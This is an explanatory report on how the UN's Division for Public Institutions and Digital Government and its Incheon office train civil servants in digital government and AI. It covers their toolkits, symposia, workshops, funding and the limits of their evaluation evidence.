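# How the UN trains civil servants to use AI: UN DESA's Division for Public Institutions and Digital Government and its Incheon office

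## What the Division and its Incheon office are

The Division for Public Institutions and Digital Government is the part of the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) that helps governments improve their public administration. It is based at UN headquarters in New York and has a small office in Incheon, South Korea, called the UN Project Office on Governance (UNPOG). Both train civil servants in digital government, and since 2024 more of that training has dealt with artificial intelligence.

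A ministry that wants help with AI can ask the Division for a workshop or advice, and its officials can take online courses and download free training material. The Division does not license or inspect AI systems or write binding rules for them, and a government that ignores its advice faces no penalty.

The UN calls this kind of help capacity-building, or capacity development. It means training, advice and exchange meant to make a government better able to do its own work. UN DESA's *Highlights 2025* (2025) describes it as turning what countries agree at UN conferences into programmes on the ground. The Department's two other jobs are servicing those conferences and producing analysis and statistics. In 2024 it received more than 105 government requests for capacity-building, on subjects from population data to forests, but it gives no separate count for the Division.

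### Mandate and structure

UN DESA is part of the UN Secretariat, the permanent staff under the Secretary-General. Within UN DESA, the Division acts as secretariat to the UN Programme in Public Administration. UN DESA's *Key Activities and Products* (2022) traces that task to General Assembly resolution 723 of October 1953 and Economic and Social Council resolution 1199 of May 1967. The Division began working on AI much later, under this general mandate to improve administration.

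An October 2025 organisation chart in UN DESA's annual report shows the Division's three branches: Digital Government, Public Service Innovation, and Institutions for SDGs. The Division's director, Juwang Zhu, was then also acting director of the division for the Sustainable Development Goals.

Besides training civil servants, the Division publishes the E-Government Survey, which ranks countries' digital government every two years, and the World Public Sector Report. It also runs the annual UN Public Service Awards and Forum, supports the Internet Governance Forum and works with national audit offices. In 2025 the UN committee that reviews the Secretariat's programmes recorded "a positive assessment" of the work on public institutions and digital government (United Nations, 2025). This assessment reflects delegates' views of a programme plan and does not measure what changed in any ministry.

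Two sets of aims underlie the training. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are the 17 goals that UN members adopted in 2015 for the year 2030, and Goal 16, on peace, justice and strong institutions, is the Division's own ground. The other set is the 11 Principles of Effective Governance for Sustainable Development. The Committee of Experts on Public Administration, a group of independent specialists whom the Division serves as secretariat, drew them up, and the Economic and Social Council endorsed them in 2018. They are voluntary and come under three headings:

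- Effectiveness: competence, sound policymaking and collaboration.
- Accountability: integrity, transparency and independent oversight.
- Inclusiveness: leaving no one behind, non-discrimination, participation, subsidiarity (leaving a decision to the lowest level of government that can take it well) and intergenerational equity.

Guidance notes set out methods for applying the principles. Under the principle of sound policymaking, for instance, UN DESA lists notes on strategic foresight, regulatory impact assessment and data sharing. None of the 11 principles is about technology. A course on AI therefore has to explain how they apply, such as what transparency requires when software helps to decide a benefit claim.

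The work is aimed more at governments with the least capacity. The UN has three overlapping categories for such countries: least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. They have been a stated priority of the Incheon office since at least 2014, and its last listed activity of 2025 was a workshop on digitalising the public sector in Solomon Islands.

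### How the Incheon office came about

The 6th Global Forum on Reinventing Government, held in Seoul in May 2005, closed with the Seoul Declaration on participatory and transparent governance. According to UNPOG's timeline, the declaration called for a UN project office to serve as "a global hub for good governance". The UN and South Korea concluded the project document in June 2006.

The office opened that September. *UN Project Office on Goverance* (Lim, 2014), a presentation by its then head to the Committee of Experts, gives the fullest account of its early years. Until 2009 the office taught general subjects such as fighting corruption, decentralisation and performance management. From 2010 it taught electronic government, starting with online services and procurement and later adding cloud computing and big data. The turn to AI is the second time the office has changed its subject to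 follow the technology.

Its activities between 2006 and 2013 reached the following numbers of people:

| Activity | Events | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| National training programmes | 11 | 752 |
| Regional workshops | 8 | 872 |
| International conferences | 11 | 3,144 |

Two thirds of the participants came to a conference rather than a training course or workshop. As evidence that the events had an effect, Lim offered four comments from officials who had attended. A Nigerian official called the insights from one forum a reference point for the country's new online services. A principal secretary from Seychelles expected some of the contacts made there to lead to projects "in due course". These comments are weak evidence because the office selected them for its own slides, though the Nigerian one refers to work that was under way.

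In a 2014 resolution, the Economic and Social Council named the office as an example of the technical projects through which the Secretariat should strengthen public administration. In June 2016, South Korea and the UN signed up for a second phase. In its speech at the ceremony, UN DESA welcomed a Korean offer to extend support until 2030, a broader mandate built around the SDGs, and a plan to reach East African countries as well as Asia and the Pacific. The office opened at its present location in Songdo, a new business district of Incheon, in December 2017. Its mandate now runs to the end of 2030, which is also the deadline for the SDGs, and there appears to be no public agreement on what follows.

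### Who pays, and who runs it

South Korea funds the Incheon office through its Ministry of the Interior and Safety. According to UNPOG, the Division supervises the office and the ministry supports it. The office's public description of itself gives neither a budget nor a headcount, and the most recent readily available figures are more than twelve years old. In April 2014, Lim reported $1 million a year for projects and 500 million won, then about $450,000, for running costs, a total of just under $1.5 million. All of it came from the ministry, which had a different name at the time. The office had ten staff, four international and six national. These figures may have changed since then, as the office has moved and has a new agreement, but they indicate its rough scale.

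The ministry supplies people as well as money. Chae Gun Chung, head of the office in 2017, had been vice minister of the interior, according to a biography from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Bokyun Shim, who took over in March 2020, had held the same rank. The present head is Hyeyoung Kim. UNPOG's *Ms. Hyeyoung Kim* lists senior posts at the interior ministry and, just before she joined the UN, a job as senior vice president at the National Information Society Agency, the state body for digital policy. That biography dates her appointment to 1 February 2024, but UNPOG welcomed a new head on its news page on 5 March 2025. The biography may have the wrong year, since the news page also reports what sound like introductory visits by the head to UN offices and the Incheon Free Economic Zone later that March.

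South Korea funds the office and is close enough to its work that it can be expected to shape it. The country has a well-regarded digital government and an interest in showing it to others. The office's early research included a study of how to expand Korean e-government systems abroad, and it planned joint publications with Korea's procurement and customs services. It has also studied Saemaul Undong, the Korean rural development campaign of the 1970s, which was still the subject of a seminar in September 2025. Korea is a useful model for many poorer countries because it built its administration quickly and with few resources. But officials who attend the training should expect Korea's experience to feature heavily, and should ask what other countries did.

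The city of Incheon hosts the office. In 2016 UN DESA thanked the city for housing two of the Department's offices, this one and the UN Office for Sustainable Development. The city also organises the Regional Symposium, the Incheon office's main annual conference, with the Division and the interior ministry. The city's contribution in cash or rent does not seem to be public.

The titles in UNPOG's list of activities give a rough measure of how much of its work concerns AI. None mentioned AI before October 2024, when the Regional Symposium, one of 12 activities listed for that year, included "AI Transformation" in its name. Four of the 13 activities listed for 2025 have AI in the title: the symposium again, a youth forum, a session on skills after generative AI, and a workshop for leaders in the Philippines on AI and strategic foresight. A course on data governance may well cover AI without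 mentioning it in the title, but most of the 2025 activities were on other subjects, such as local government, disaster risk and social inclusion.

### Budget cuts and UN80

The Division's New York staff depend on a UN budget that is shrinking. In March 2025 the Secretary-General launched the UN80 Initiative, a reform to make operations cheaper, review the tasks that member states have given the UN, and change its structure. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), the first budget to come out of the initiative, proposed to cut UN DESA's regular budget from $106.6 million in 2025 to $86.3 million in 2026, and its posts from 499 to 392. The proposal would abolish 96 posts and move 14 others, along with $2.7 million, to another department.

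The Department expected to produce fewer reports and to issue some publications late. It also said it would hold fewer in-person workshops and rely more on online and hybrid ones, while trying to maintain their quality. Online courses cost less and reach more people, so this change may do little harm to a general introduction to AI. It does more harm to workshops meant to bring officials from several ministries into one room to draft a plan.

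It is unclear how much of the cut falls on the Division. The proposal gives figures only for UN DESA as a whole. The General Assembly then adopted a total UN budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, according to the headline of IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, but a figure for the Division is again hard to find. The library record for the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2027* (2026) does not settle the question yet, because it covers only UN DESA's programme plan and a second part is still to come. There also seems to be no public decision under UN80 to merge, move or close the Division or the Incheon office.

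The Incheon office is probably better protected from budget cuts than the Division. Its founding agreement set up a trust fund with the Korean ministry, so its money does not come out of the regular budget that the Assembly is cutting. It was still hiring on 30 July 2026, when it advertised on UNPOG's *Employment & Internships* page for a consultant to work on a toolkit on the legal framework for data governance. The cuts could still affect the office indirectly, because it would have less to draw on if the Division had fewer people in New York to write course material and supervise projects.

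### The Global AI Hub bid

Incheon wants a much larger UN presence. The South Korean government plans a "Global AI Hub" to bring the AI work of UN agencies to the country, and cities are competing to host it. Choosing the site has a budget of 500 million won, from a supplementary budget passed in April 2026, according to *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화* (박, 2026), a report in Korea's *Electronic Times*. The science ministry leads the selection with the National Information Society Agency, where the head of the Incheon office used to work.

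Incheon's main argument in its bid to host the hub is that 15 international organisations are already based in Songdo. In July 2026 the city gathered their representatives and asked them to back the bid. The mayor, Park Chandae, described the hub as a UN-affiliated platform that would set global AI standards and ethical norms and share technology with developing countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives* (2026). Sharing technology would be close to what the Division and its Incheon office already do, but setting standards would go well beyond their current work.

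Later reporting describes a more modest hub. 김 (2026), in *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*, describes a campus where staff of international organisations would work side by side, run joint projects on problems such as climate, health, food and jobs, and discuss policies and standards. To strengthen its bid, Incheon is forming a council of companies, universities and public bodies, due to start on 16 December 2026, and is offering its airport and port as test sites for AI systems. The city expects the government to open the competition in December, take proposals in January 2027 and choose a site around February. As of early December 2026, no winner has been chosen, and public accounts of the bid mention no role for the Incheon office.

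## Training toolkits and online courses

The Division's main training material is the Curriculum on Governance for the SDGs, a set of toolkits. Each toolkit is a ready-made course on one subject, with slides, readings, exercises and case studies. The Division has too few staff to teach the world's civil servants itself, so it trains trainers at national schools of public administration, who then teach officials in their own countries.

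### How the Curriculum works

A toolkit usually reaches a classroom in five steps:

1. The Division picks a subject, partly according to what governments and schools ask for, and outside experts help to write the material.
2. Reviewers from other organisations comment on the draft, and the Division tries it out in webinars.
3. Trainers from schools of public administration learn how to use it.
4. They adapt it to their country. They can drop modules, combine modules from several toolkits and add local plans and problems.
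5. They teach it to officials, over three or five days in person or in a shorter version online.

The material remains free to download from the website of the UN Public Administration Network (UNPAN). UN DESA's *Curriculum on Governance for the Sustainable Development Goals* calls the toolkits "living documents", which the Division plans to update as schools and governments send feedback. Free downloads distribute the material at little cost, but they make it hard for the Division to know who teaches it.

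UN DESA's *Governance for the Sustainable Development Goals*, the 2021 guide to the Curriculum, lists 11 toolkits. The Incheon office shares the credit for four of them:

- governance from national to local level
- government innovation for the social inclusion of vulnerable groups
- disaster risk, governance and technology
- e-government for women's empowerment, with UN ESCAP, the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific

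The other seven cover mindsets in public institutions, transparency and ethics, institutional arrangements, innovation and digital government, the implementation of digital government, integrated policies, and recovery planning. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai later wrote another toolkit, with guidance from the Incheon office, on the skills and institutions that digital government needs. UN ESCAP's *Advancing Digital Government Transformation for Accelerating the Implementation of the SDGs* counts this toolkit as part of the Curriculum.

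### A five-day course, day by day

The 2021 toolkit "Innovation and Digital Government for Public Service Delivery" is a good example, because the Division has published its slides, agenda and assessment form. Theresa Pardo and Donna Canestraro of the Center for Technology in Government at the University at Albany supplied much of the content. Reviewers came from the UN University, UN-Habitat and two Caribbean regional bodies.

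The course has 27 modules, not counting the daily wrap-ups: 21 for teaching and exercises, five morning welcomes and a closing ceremony. UN DESA's *Innovation and Digital Government for Public Service Delivery* (2022), a handbook based on the toolkit, recommends groups of 10 to 15 people who attend the whole course, since each exercise uses the results of earlier ones.

**Day 1** begins with a local official presenting the country's national development plan, according to the slides in UN DESA's *Innovation and Digital Government for Public Service Delivery*. One group then discusses what will make the plan hard to achieve, while another discusses how local conditions will affect it. In the afternoon, each participant fills in the Digital Government Capability Assessment (DGCA), a questionnaire about how ready their government is to run digital services.

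The current version, which UN DESA (2021) published as a separate handbook, has 100 statements under six headings. Participants score each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Heading | Statements | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 11 | The ministry has a chief information officer |
| Strategy | 15 | The ministry pays for staff to find errors in its data |
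| Governance | 20 | IT staff can judge vendors' proposals |
| Legal | 26 | The law on digital signatures works |
| Technology | 21 | Staff receive cybersecurity training |
| Workforce development | 7 | Civil servants have had IT training |

The handbook warns against using the scores to rank countries. They are meant to start a discussion about where to invest, and they would make a poor ranking anyway. The form describes what a 5, a 3 and a 1 look like to help participants choose a score, but some of these descriptions are wrong. One statement is about whether the government's web portal joins up services, but its descriptions are about internet access in local offices. For electronic records policies, the descriptions of a 3 and a 1 are identical. A trainer should correct the form before handing it out.

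On **Day 2**, participants combine their individual scores into a shared view. Six groups each take one heading and compare their answers. This is probably the most useful part of the assessment, since an IT manager and a budget officer may score the same ministry very differently. Participants then study who uses a service, which partners could help provide it, and what resources those partners would bring. UN DESA notes in the slides that this kind of stakeholder analysis rests on assumptions about cause and effect and does not produce enough hard data for firm conclusions.

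**Day 3** covers how to judge what a project would be worth, and to whom, using the public value framework, which includes benefits beyond cost savings. A system to monitor parolees, for instance, might save little money but make streets safer. In UN DESA's slides, a team first describes a project, lists the people it affects and grades them A, B or C by importance. For each group, it then rates seven kinds of value: economic, social, political, strategic, ideological, quality of life, and trust in officials as stewards. It also explains how the project would produce that value, for example by making a service more efficient or a decision more transparent. Finally, it compares the project with the ministry's others. The rest of the day covers innovation labs and design thinking, which means testing rough versions of a service with its users.

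On **Day 4**, each group plots the six headings of the assessment on a chart of "do-ability" against priority and discusses how to make the important but difficult ones more feasible. UN DESA presents the chart as a way to avoid work that is easy but achieves little. The groups then draft an action plan. The day ends with a case study of a Bangladeshi system for registering changes of land ownership online. The paper process it was meant to replace took up to 60 days and often required three or four visits to an office.

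On **Day 5** the whole class ranks the recommended actions and discusses which changes would create the most value.

By the end, a ministry team would have its assessment scores, a graded list of the people its project affects, a chart of priorities and an action plan in the form of a table with a row for each action. The example plan below uses the toolkit's headings, with invented entries for a ministry that wants to buy an AI chatbot.

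| Heading | What the team writes down | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Action step | What it needs to do | Train six procurement staff to judge bids for AI systems |
| By whom | Who is responsible | Head of procurement |
| By when | Completion date | 30 June 2027 |
| Resources | What it has and still needs | Has a training room; needs an outside expert |
| Barriers | Who might resist, and how | Departments that want to buy at once |
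| Communication | Whom to inform, and who does it | The IT director updates the digital agency monthly |
| Performance indicator | How it will measure success | A trained official scores every AI bid |

A plan like this is specific enough to check a year later, but it is only a draft, and the participants who wrote it may not control the budget. According to the 2022 handbook, the training has the most impact when senior decision-makers support it, digital government is already a national priority, and participants are keen to apply what they learn. These conditions are sensible, but they make the course harder to evaluate, because a government that meets all of them might well have improved without it.

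### How much of it is about AI

This toolkit contains very little about AI. AI is absent from the module titles, the 100 statements of the assessment, and the slides on national plans, public value and action planning. The Day 2 slides use the World Wide Web as their example of an innovation.

Two later texts that draw on the toolkit add little about AI. None of the 2022 handbook's five chapters is on AI. The Fudan team's *Training Toolkit on “Capacities for Digital Government Transformation”*, by Zheng, Qi and colleagues, includes AI in its list of abbreviations and has a section on the risks of digital technology, but it has no chapter on AI.

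The omission was understandable in 2021, before most officials had used a chatbot, but it is harder to defend now that officials who take the course may already be using AI at work. The assessment is still useful in part, because it covers good data, staff who can judge a vendor's proposal, and clarity about who owns the software, all of which a ministry needs when it buys an AI system. It does not cover whether anyone tests a system for errors or bias, whether a person reviews its decisions, or how a citizen can appeal. Adding a dozen statements on these points would be a small job, and the Division has promised to keep the toolkits up to date.

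### Online courses

The Incheon office also teaches two of its toolkit subjects as "blended" online courses, which combine self-study with live sessions. *2026 Blended eLearning Courses on Public Governance and SDG Implementation*, a notice from the German disaster-reduction organisation DKKV, describes the latest round, which ran from 16 February to 10 April 2026. One course covered coordination between national and local government, the other covered including people in vulnerable situations in public services and decisions, and neither was about AI.

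To earn a certificate, participants had to complete quizzes, participate actively in at least two live sessions and submit an action plan. These requirements are stricter than those for the certificate of attendance that the Curriculum normally offers. The notice mentions no follow-up on the action plans, so participants could apparently earn the certificate even if the ministry never used their plans.

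UN DESA also has a Digital Learning Centre, an online platform for the whole department. The department's *Embracing UN 2.0 and the Quintet of Change* reports that over 9,450 participants from 185 countries have used its training. This figure covers the department's work in general, so it does not show how many people studied digital government or AI, and some participants may not have finished a course. It is unclear whether the centre offers a course on AI.

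### What the evaluations measure

The public evidence on the Curriculum mostly covers attendance and participants' opinions of the courses. There is less evidence on what participants learned or whether they later worked differently.

The largest set of figures comes from 2021, when the Division piloted the toolkits. Adriana Alberti, who led the Division's capacity development unit, presented the results in *Launch of the Governance for the Sustainable Development Goals Capacity Development Curriculum*. She reported 970 participants in 36 webinars that covered over 100 countries, an average of about 27 people per webinar. Of the participants, 94% said they would apply what they had learned. This is encouraging, but people who have just finished a free course tend to answer generously and may not act on their intentions. The slides do not give the number who answered or any later check on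 what they did.

The comments that Alberti quoted are also about the material rather than any change at work. One participant said the toolkit "looks nice and well-designed", and another thought it could help train younger public servants.

The pilots at least showed that trainers can adapt the material. In February and March 2021, officials from 13 Caribbean countries took the digital government course in five online sessions. CARICOM's *Innovation, Digital Government and Public Service Delivery for Sustainable Development* describes the series as an adaptation of the toolkit that moved online because of the pandemic. The Division worked with Caribbean organisations that know the region's administrations, and this probably did more than the slides to make the course relevant.

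The training of trainers is harder to judge. UN DESA's *Report on Training of Trainers of the Toolkit on Innovation* (2023) describes a three-and-a-half-hour session on 29 November 2022 for schools in Asia and the Pacific. It lists 29 participants from 11 countries, besides the organisers and a few others. Participants spent 45 minutes describing their countries' problems, 70 minutes hearing about two toolkits and an hour discussing how to use them.

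This is enough time to introduce a five-day course but not to learn how to teach it. The Division had expected participants to leave able to deliver the training and develop an action plan. By the end, participants agreed that follow-up sessions would be useful, partly to develop that plan. The report includes a survey of those who chose to respond, but it can only show what they thought of the session. The model depends on participants going on to teach the toolkit to officials, and there seems to be no public count of how many of the 29 did so or how many officials they taught.

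Some of the missing evidence should be easy to collect, and even a modest follow-up would reveal more about the training than another attendance figure. The Incheon office could publish quiz scores from its blended courses, ideally with a test at the start for comparison. It could also ask participants after a year which steps of their action plans they had completed. UN DESA's *Guide for Facilitators* already includes a sample evaluation survey for trainers, so some schools may already have results.

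### Overlap with other UN courses

Elsewhere in the UN, UNESCO and Oxford's Saïd Business School were due to launch a course for officials, "AI and Digital Transformation in Government", on 10 November 2025. It is free, takes 12 hours and leads to a joint certificate, according to AI for Good's *Equipping Civil Servants for the AI-Era*. The modules cover human rights, ethics, data governance, inclusive services and leadership, and participants practise with generative AI tools. The course is open to civil servants at any level, who need no technical background. It was due to start in English and Spanish, with French, Portuguese and Arabic to follow. The Curriculum's toolkits, by contrast, are listed in English only in its 2021 guide.

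UNESCO developed the course with an alliance of over 50 public administration training organisations. The Division also relies on such organisations to spread its toolkits. A small national school might therefore receive material from both UN bodies, with different terms and exercises, and have to work out how the two sets fit together.

A third provider, APCICT, is a UN ESCAP training centre in Incheon, where the Division also has an office. It lists modules called "AI Governance for Policymakers and Civil Servants" and "The Ethics of AI" (APCICT, 2026). Its catalogue also includes digital government and data governance, which are the Division's subjects.

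UNESCO's course and the Division's toolkit serve different purposes, which is a fair reason to keep both despite falling UN budgets and the appearance of duplication. The course gives an individual a general introduction to AI, while the toolkit helps a group of colleagues assess their government and write a plan. Officials could take the 12-hour course first and then spend the workshop on their own ministry's problems. The case for separate training is weaker for APCICT, which covers similar subjects for the same region from the same city as the Division's Incheon office. It would also be weaker if the Division wrote its own general introduction to AI, since it could instead add AI questions to its assessment and refer officials to UNESCO's course for the basics.

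## What officials are taught about AI

The Division teaches officials about AI mostly outside the Curriculum, through conferences, short workshops and policy briefs. The Incheon office provides much of this teaching. Officials usually listen to invited experts for two or three days, so what they learn depends heavily on who is speaking.

### The Regional Symposium

The change of subject is clearest in the Regional Symposium. Its 2022 theme was "Effective Governance and Digital Transformation" (UN DESA, 2022), but the 2024 title had "AI Transformation" instead. The concept note for the 2024 meeting, UN DESA's *8th Regional Symposium on Effective Governance and AI Transformation* (2024), defines AI transformation as bringing AI into government to improve operations and services and to encourage innovation. Under this definition, a ministry that tested an AI system and rejected it for good reasons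 would not count as having transformed.

The 2024 meeting ran from 30 October to 1 November, in Incheon and online. UN DESA's draft agenda lists senior officials from Papua New Guinea, the Philippines and Burundi, along with speakers from the OECD, ITU and UNESCO. The four main sessions covered AI in public administration, digital inclusion, early warning of disasters, and ethics. The ethics session, which was meant to cover privacy, had 90 minutes for three talks and questions. The mayor of Anyang, a Korean city, was due to present an AI surveillance system for transport safety in a forum on smart cities, though it would have made a good test case for the ethics session.

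The ninth symposium, held on 24–26 September 2025 (UNPAN, 2025), dealt with AI in more detail. UNPOG's *9th Regional Symposium on Effective Governance and AI Transformation* (2025) lists sessions on AI governance, inclusive services, public-sector skills, and the move from generative AI, which produces text or images, to agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The symposium also aimed to promote readiness assessments, which check whether a government has the staff, infrastructure and rules to use AI.

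In a video message, UN DESA head Li Junhua called AI the "catalyst" that would get the SDGs back on track (Li, 2025, *High-Level Session of the 9th Regional Symposium*). Li suggested using it to speed up services, plan cities and involve people in decisions, and said that technology must serve humanity. The message included no evidence that AI had moved any country closer to the goals.

UNPOG offers slides and recordings from 2025, but there seems to be no public outcome report for either year, so it is hard to find out what either meeting concluded. The office asked participants for feedback through a form, *2025 Regional Symposium* (2025), which required their names and email addresses. This probably made them less willing to criticise their hosts, and the results do not seem to be public.

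A tenth symposium would have been due in 2026, but there is no public sign that one took place.

The office also runs a yearly Youth Forum with the Korean interior ministry and the city. The 2025 forum was about young people's ideas for using AI in sustainable development, according to UN DESA's *9th Youth Forum on SDG Implementation* (2025). The forum introduces students to the subject but does not train civil servants. The 2024 winners had a slot to present their project at that year's symposium.

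### Skills after generative AI: the Samarkand workshop

The best record of what officials hear about AI comes from a workshop that the Incheon office organised in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, on 23 and 24 June 2025, during the UN Public Service Forum. By then Changseob Han had replaced Hyeyoung Kim as head of the office, and was probably the new head it welcomed in March 2025.

UN DESA's concept note, *Skilling, and Upskilling the Public Sector Workforce* (2025), identifies two main gaps: many civil servants lack advanced IT and data-analysis skills, and governments have too few people who can build, train and maintain AI systems. The workshop report, *Skilling and Upskilling the Public Sector Workforce* (2025), adds that leaders need to understand how AI systems fit together and how to manage change, while the staff who run projects need data literacy and quicker ways of buying technology. Workshop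 participants also thought that governments undervalue collaboration and trust-building.

Training alone will not close these gaps. Piret Tõnurist of the OECD presented a review of more than 200 government uses of AI, most of them still pilots. Teams had not evaluated their projects systematically, data was uneven, and senior leaders had often not committed to expanding what worked. These problems could keep a ministry's projects at the pilot stage even if all its staff were trained.

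The speakers described several ways to train people:

- Canada's Institute of Public Administration ran a four-part online series on AI basics, productivity tools, writing prompts and examples from other governments. A thousand people joined the first session, and thousands went on to earn certificates.
- Singapore requires all public officers to learn the basics of generative AI. It has separate training for leaders and technical staff, and credits that encourage people to keep learning.
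- KPMG, a consultancy, proposed breaking each job into tasks, deciding which ones AI could do, and training staff with demonstrations from their own work.

UN DESA reports how many people took the Canadian course but not what they could do afterwards. The Singaporean model is probably the most useful for a large government, because it reaches officials who would not volunteer for training. A small island state might do better to start by training the few people who buy software and handle sensitive data.

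Anita Palcich of KPMG gave two of the nine talks, on behalf of a training centre that the firm runs with Microsoft. The workshop recommended training that is not tied to one product, but the same recommendation names Microsoft Copilot as a tool to demonstrate. Companies know their products well and can be good teachers, but a government with little money needs someone with nothing to sell to explain the costs and alternatives.

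The most debatable recommendation is to begin training before policies are perfect. Starting early has merit because officials may already be using chatbots, and practice helps a ministry find out which rules it needs. But staff could put citizens' medical or tax records into a public chatbot before anyone tells them not to. A one-page interim rule would remove much of this risk. It could ban staff from entering personal data into unapproved tools and from letting AI decide anyone's case.

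Korea's government aims to introduce AI in 95% of public institutions by 2030, according to a talk by Woolim Jang of the National Information Society Agency. But most of the services Jang described were still proofs of concept because of worries about the security of internal data. The target counts institutions that have AI, so Korea could meet it without improving any service.

Participants returned twice to Australia's "robo-debt" scandal as a warning. From 2015 the government used an automated system to find overpaid benefits. The system spread people's yearly income evenly over fortnights and demanded money that many did not owe. UN DESA concludes that poor data and missing safeguards lead to failure. But the calculation also had no basis in law, and better data matching would not have made it legal. Officials should also learn to ask whether the law allows what they want a system to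 do.

### Using foresight to reduce AI risk

Strategic foresight means planning for several possible futures instead of one forecast. UN DESA's Policy Brief No. 174, from May 2025, explains how governments can use it to deal with AI. Its author, Prabin Maharjan, works at the Incheon office. Maharjan (2025) argues that AI is developing too unpredictably for governments to wait and react, and lists seven areas of risk from an earlier UN report:

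- human rights, including biased decisions in criminal justice, hiring and social services
- privacy and mass surveillance
- security, including cyberattacks and autonomous weapons
- lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power in a few companies
- systems that nobody can explain or answer for when they cause harm
- weak international cooperation, with countries competing to have the loosest rules
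- the energy needed to train large models

The brief also covers false information, whether people spread it deliberately or a language model generates it. Maharjan cites a survey of 348 experts in which 78% were concerned or very concerned that AI's damage to reliable information would get substantially worse within 18 months. The figure was 75% for the use of AI by states in war and 67% for discrimination. The experts came from the networks of a UN technology office and advisory body, so they do not represent the whole field. An ordinary ministry has little control over their top worries, such as AI in war, but a benefits office can check whether its own software discriminates.

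The method has three steps and 11 tools, and a planning team picks a few of the tools. For example, a ministry might want AI to sort housing benefit claims into those to pay at once and those for an official to check.

The first step is to understand what is changing. In horizon scanning, the team looks for early signs of change, such as claimants starting to write their applications with chatbots. With a futures triangle, it compares the future it wants (perhaps quick payments), the pressures of the present (a growing backlog) and the obstacles left by the past (old records that leave out people with informal jobs). The team then uses a futures wheel to trace consequences. For example, simple claims might go through faster, but people whose claims the system flags might wait longer, and some of them might fall behind with the rent.

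In the second step, the team imagines possible futures. It could write one scenario in which the system works well, another in which the supplier's update makes it flag far more single parents, and a third in which a court demands a reason for every refusal. In a role-playing exercise called matrix policy gaming, officials could act as the claimant, the supplier, the minister and the ombudsman, and might discover that each expects someone else to notice the mistakes.

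The third step is to plan action by backcasting. The team starts with the desired result, for example that by 2030 nobody loses housing benefit without a decision by a named official. It works backwards to what this requires, such as enough trained staff and a working appeals process, and lists the changes in a "change agenda". It then tests the draft plan against each scenario, which the brief calls wind tunnel testing. In the second scenario, the ministry would not know that the supplier had changed the model, so it could add a contract clause requiring notice and a new test before every update.

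The exercise is worthwhile if it produces a clause like that before anyone signs the contract. But it does not measure how often the system is wrong. To find that out, staff would need to run the system on past claims, have experienced officials check the results, and compare the errors for different groups. Maharjan does not explain how to test an AI system, so a ministry that followed only the brief could still buy a bad one, even if its scenarios were excellent.

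There is also little evidence yet that the method reduces AI risk. The brief's examples of the tools in use come from Rwanda, Cabo Verde, Mauritius and the Dominican Republic, and concern urbanisation, government structures and national planning rather than AI. Maharjan has stronger grounds for recommending several tools together and for warning that divisions between departments can get in the way.

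The brief also argues that existing laws are insufficient for AI and that governments need new ones. This may be true of some new capabilities but is less convincing for benefit claims, where laws on administration, privacy and discrimination often already apply. Robo-debt was unlawful without any law on AI. A ministry should first find out which existing rules its plan would break.

A later brief, UN DESA's *Institutionalizing Foresight*, says that foresight should be a continuing process linked to every major policy and budget decision. This is sensible advice for AI, since a scenario written before the last model update may already be out of date, but following it would be a lot of work for a small planning department.

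### The Manila workshop and the events of 2026

The Incheon office held a workshop on strategic foresight and AI in Manila on 19–20 November 2025, with the Philippine interior and planning departments among the organisers. UNPOG's *Leadership Workshop on Strategic Foresight and AI Nexus* (2025) describes an invitation-only event for national and local officials, technical staff and experts. The workshop aimed to help officials anticipate problems and make policy with several possible futures in mind, using the UN's principles of effective governance and its guidance note on foresight.

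UNPOG presents the workshop as a follow-up to the symposium two months earlier. According to the announcement, it came about because the Philippines' Local Government Academy and EROPA, a regional public administration body, had told UN DESA that they needed this kind of training. This is better evidence of demand than an attendance figure, because the Academy trains local officials and wanted more, but it does not show that the training worked. UNPOG called the workshop "groundbreaking" in a headline, but there appears to be no public account of a plan or policy that came out of it.

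UN DESA has also contributed to AI training run by others. On 24–25 June 2026, more than 40 officials and practitioners from Central Asia, the Caucasus and the Asia-Pacific region met in Tbilisi for a workshop on balancing efficiency and the public interest. UNDP's *Using AI in the public interest* (2026) lists UN DESA among several organisations that gave presentations. The workshop was part of a 12-country project run by UNDP (the UN's development agency), the Korean interior ministry, the National Information Society Agency and the Astana Civil Service Hub in Kazakhstan. The Korean ministry also funds the Incheon office.

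UN DESA also organised a workshop on AI governance in Hangzhou, China, for senior officials from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials*. Topics included national AI strategies, public services and small businesses. It is unclear whether the Division took part.

### What "responsible use" means

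The Division often tells officials to use AI responsibly, but it has no single definition of what this involves. The closest is the list of ten UNESCO principles in the concept note for the 2024 symposium. In short, they call for:

- proportionate use that does no harm
- safety and security
- privacy and data protection
- governance that adapts and involves different groups
- responsibility and accountability
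- transparency and explainability
- human oversight
- sustainability
- public awareness and literacy
- fairness and non-discrimination

People are meant to stay answerable, and speakers in Samarkand repeatedly said that AI should support human judgement and not replace it. But UN DESA does not say which person should be answerable. In the housing benefit example, it could be the official who handles the claim, the head of the department or the manager who bought the system. Someone who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day is formally in charge but has little time to disagree. Each system needs a named official with the time to check it and the power to switch it off.

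The advice on checking is strongest on data. Officials learn to prefer small, representative datasets to large, unsorted ones, and to look for bias. The material also calls for continuous monitoring, and under the Korean guidelines presented in Samarkand, officials should check that AI output is accurate. But the advice includes no suggested limit on wrong refusals and no rule about who should do the testing, so two ministries could both claim to follow it while accepting very different numbers of mistakes.

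Citizens get the least practical attention. The UNESCO list includes transparency and explainability, and Korean law requires transparency about automated decisions. The Samarkand recommendations do not set out what a ministry should tell a person whose claim it has refused, or mention appeals. At a minimum, a refusal letter should state that the ministry used AI, give the main reason and explain how to have a person review the claim.

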